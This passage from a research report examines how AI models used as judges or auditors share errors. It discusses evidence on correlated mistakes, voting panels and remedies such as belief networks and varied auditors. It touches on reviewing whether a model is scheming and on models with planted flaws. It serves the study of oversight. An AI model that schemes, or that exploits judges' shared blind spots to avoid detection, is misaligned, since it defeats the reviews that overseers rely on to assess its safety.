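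Using models from different companies may therefore help less than hoped. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different providers as between three of Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap in errors between models from the same developer, though, so changing developers may still be worthwhile. It also found more overlap among more accurate models, which fits Hossain and colleagues' results and is a problem for plans to use the best models to check one another.

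Taking a vote among models does not solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a person reviewing a panel's work should read the dissenting answers, especially on important questions.

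These tests involved forecasting, law and comparing short answers. Nobody seems to have measured the same overlap for judgements about alignment research, where it could be higher or lower.

### Ways to deal with shared errors

One remedy is to map how the pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, which specialists in safety-critical systems have proposed for this purpose. An assessor draws each assumption and result as a box, connects the boxes that affect one another, and gives each connection a probability. The example of ten papers is a very small network. Drawing a network forces assessors to state their assumptions, but they can include only those they have noticed, and they still have to estimate numbers such as the 10%. Bowkis and colleagues call the technique promising but do not report a trial of it on alignment research.

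They also suggest testing whether agents can reason about linked events. Suppose two neighbouring airports each have a 5% chance of closing tomorrow. An agent that treats the closures as independent will put the chance of both closing at 0.25%, but one snowstorm could close both, so the true figure may be closer to 5%. Anyone can check the answers to questions like this a day later. Such questions would show whether an agent notices a common cause in a familiar subject, though it might still miss one in alignment research.

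A second remedy is to rely on fewer, more informative studies. No single experiment can settle whether a model is scheming, so reviewers have to combine results from many. To reduce that number, Bowkis and colleagues propose that an agent periodically turn a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check properly. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original ones, and the accuracy of its predictions would measure how good the new studies are. This is still only a proposal. It would save reviewers a lot of reading, but if the original papers all share a false assumption, new studies that predict their conclusions perfectly may well share it too.

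Using varied models and methods is the remedy with the most evidence, but the results are mixed. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker open models to six leading ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, and the majority's accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5%. However, the added models made different mistakes partly because they made more mistakes, and a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok was more accurate, at 93.3%.

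Hossain and colleagues also recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which mistakes the judges share. Their tool uses these examples to choose among several ways of combining votes. On eight outside datasets, it chose a majority vote every time, so more elaborate rules may seldom be necessary. Researchers can still use the trusted examples to decide how much weight to give a unanimous verdict. In alignment, the examples would have to come from tests with known answers, such as models with planted flaws, and those tests may not reveal the mistakes that judges share about natural flaws.

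Varying how results are checked may help more than adding judges. The August study's benchmarks came from many different research groups and used several kinds of scoring, so a single flaw is unlikely to have affected them all. The main study's audits, by contrast, all relied on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Repeating those audits with other auditors would therefore be more useful for an overall safety assessment than having the same agents and auditor work on an eleventh failure.
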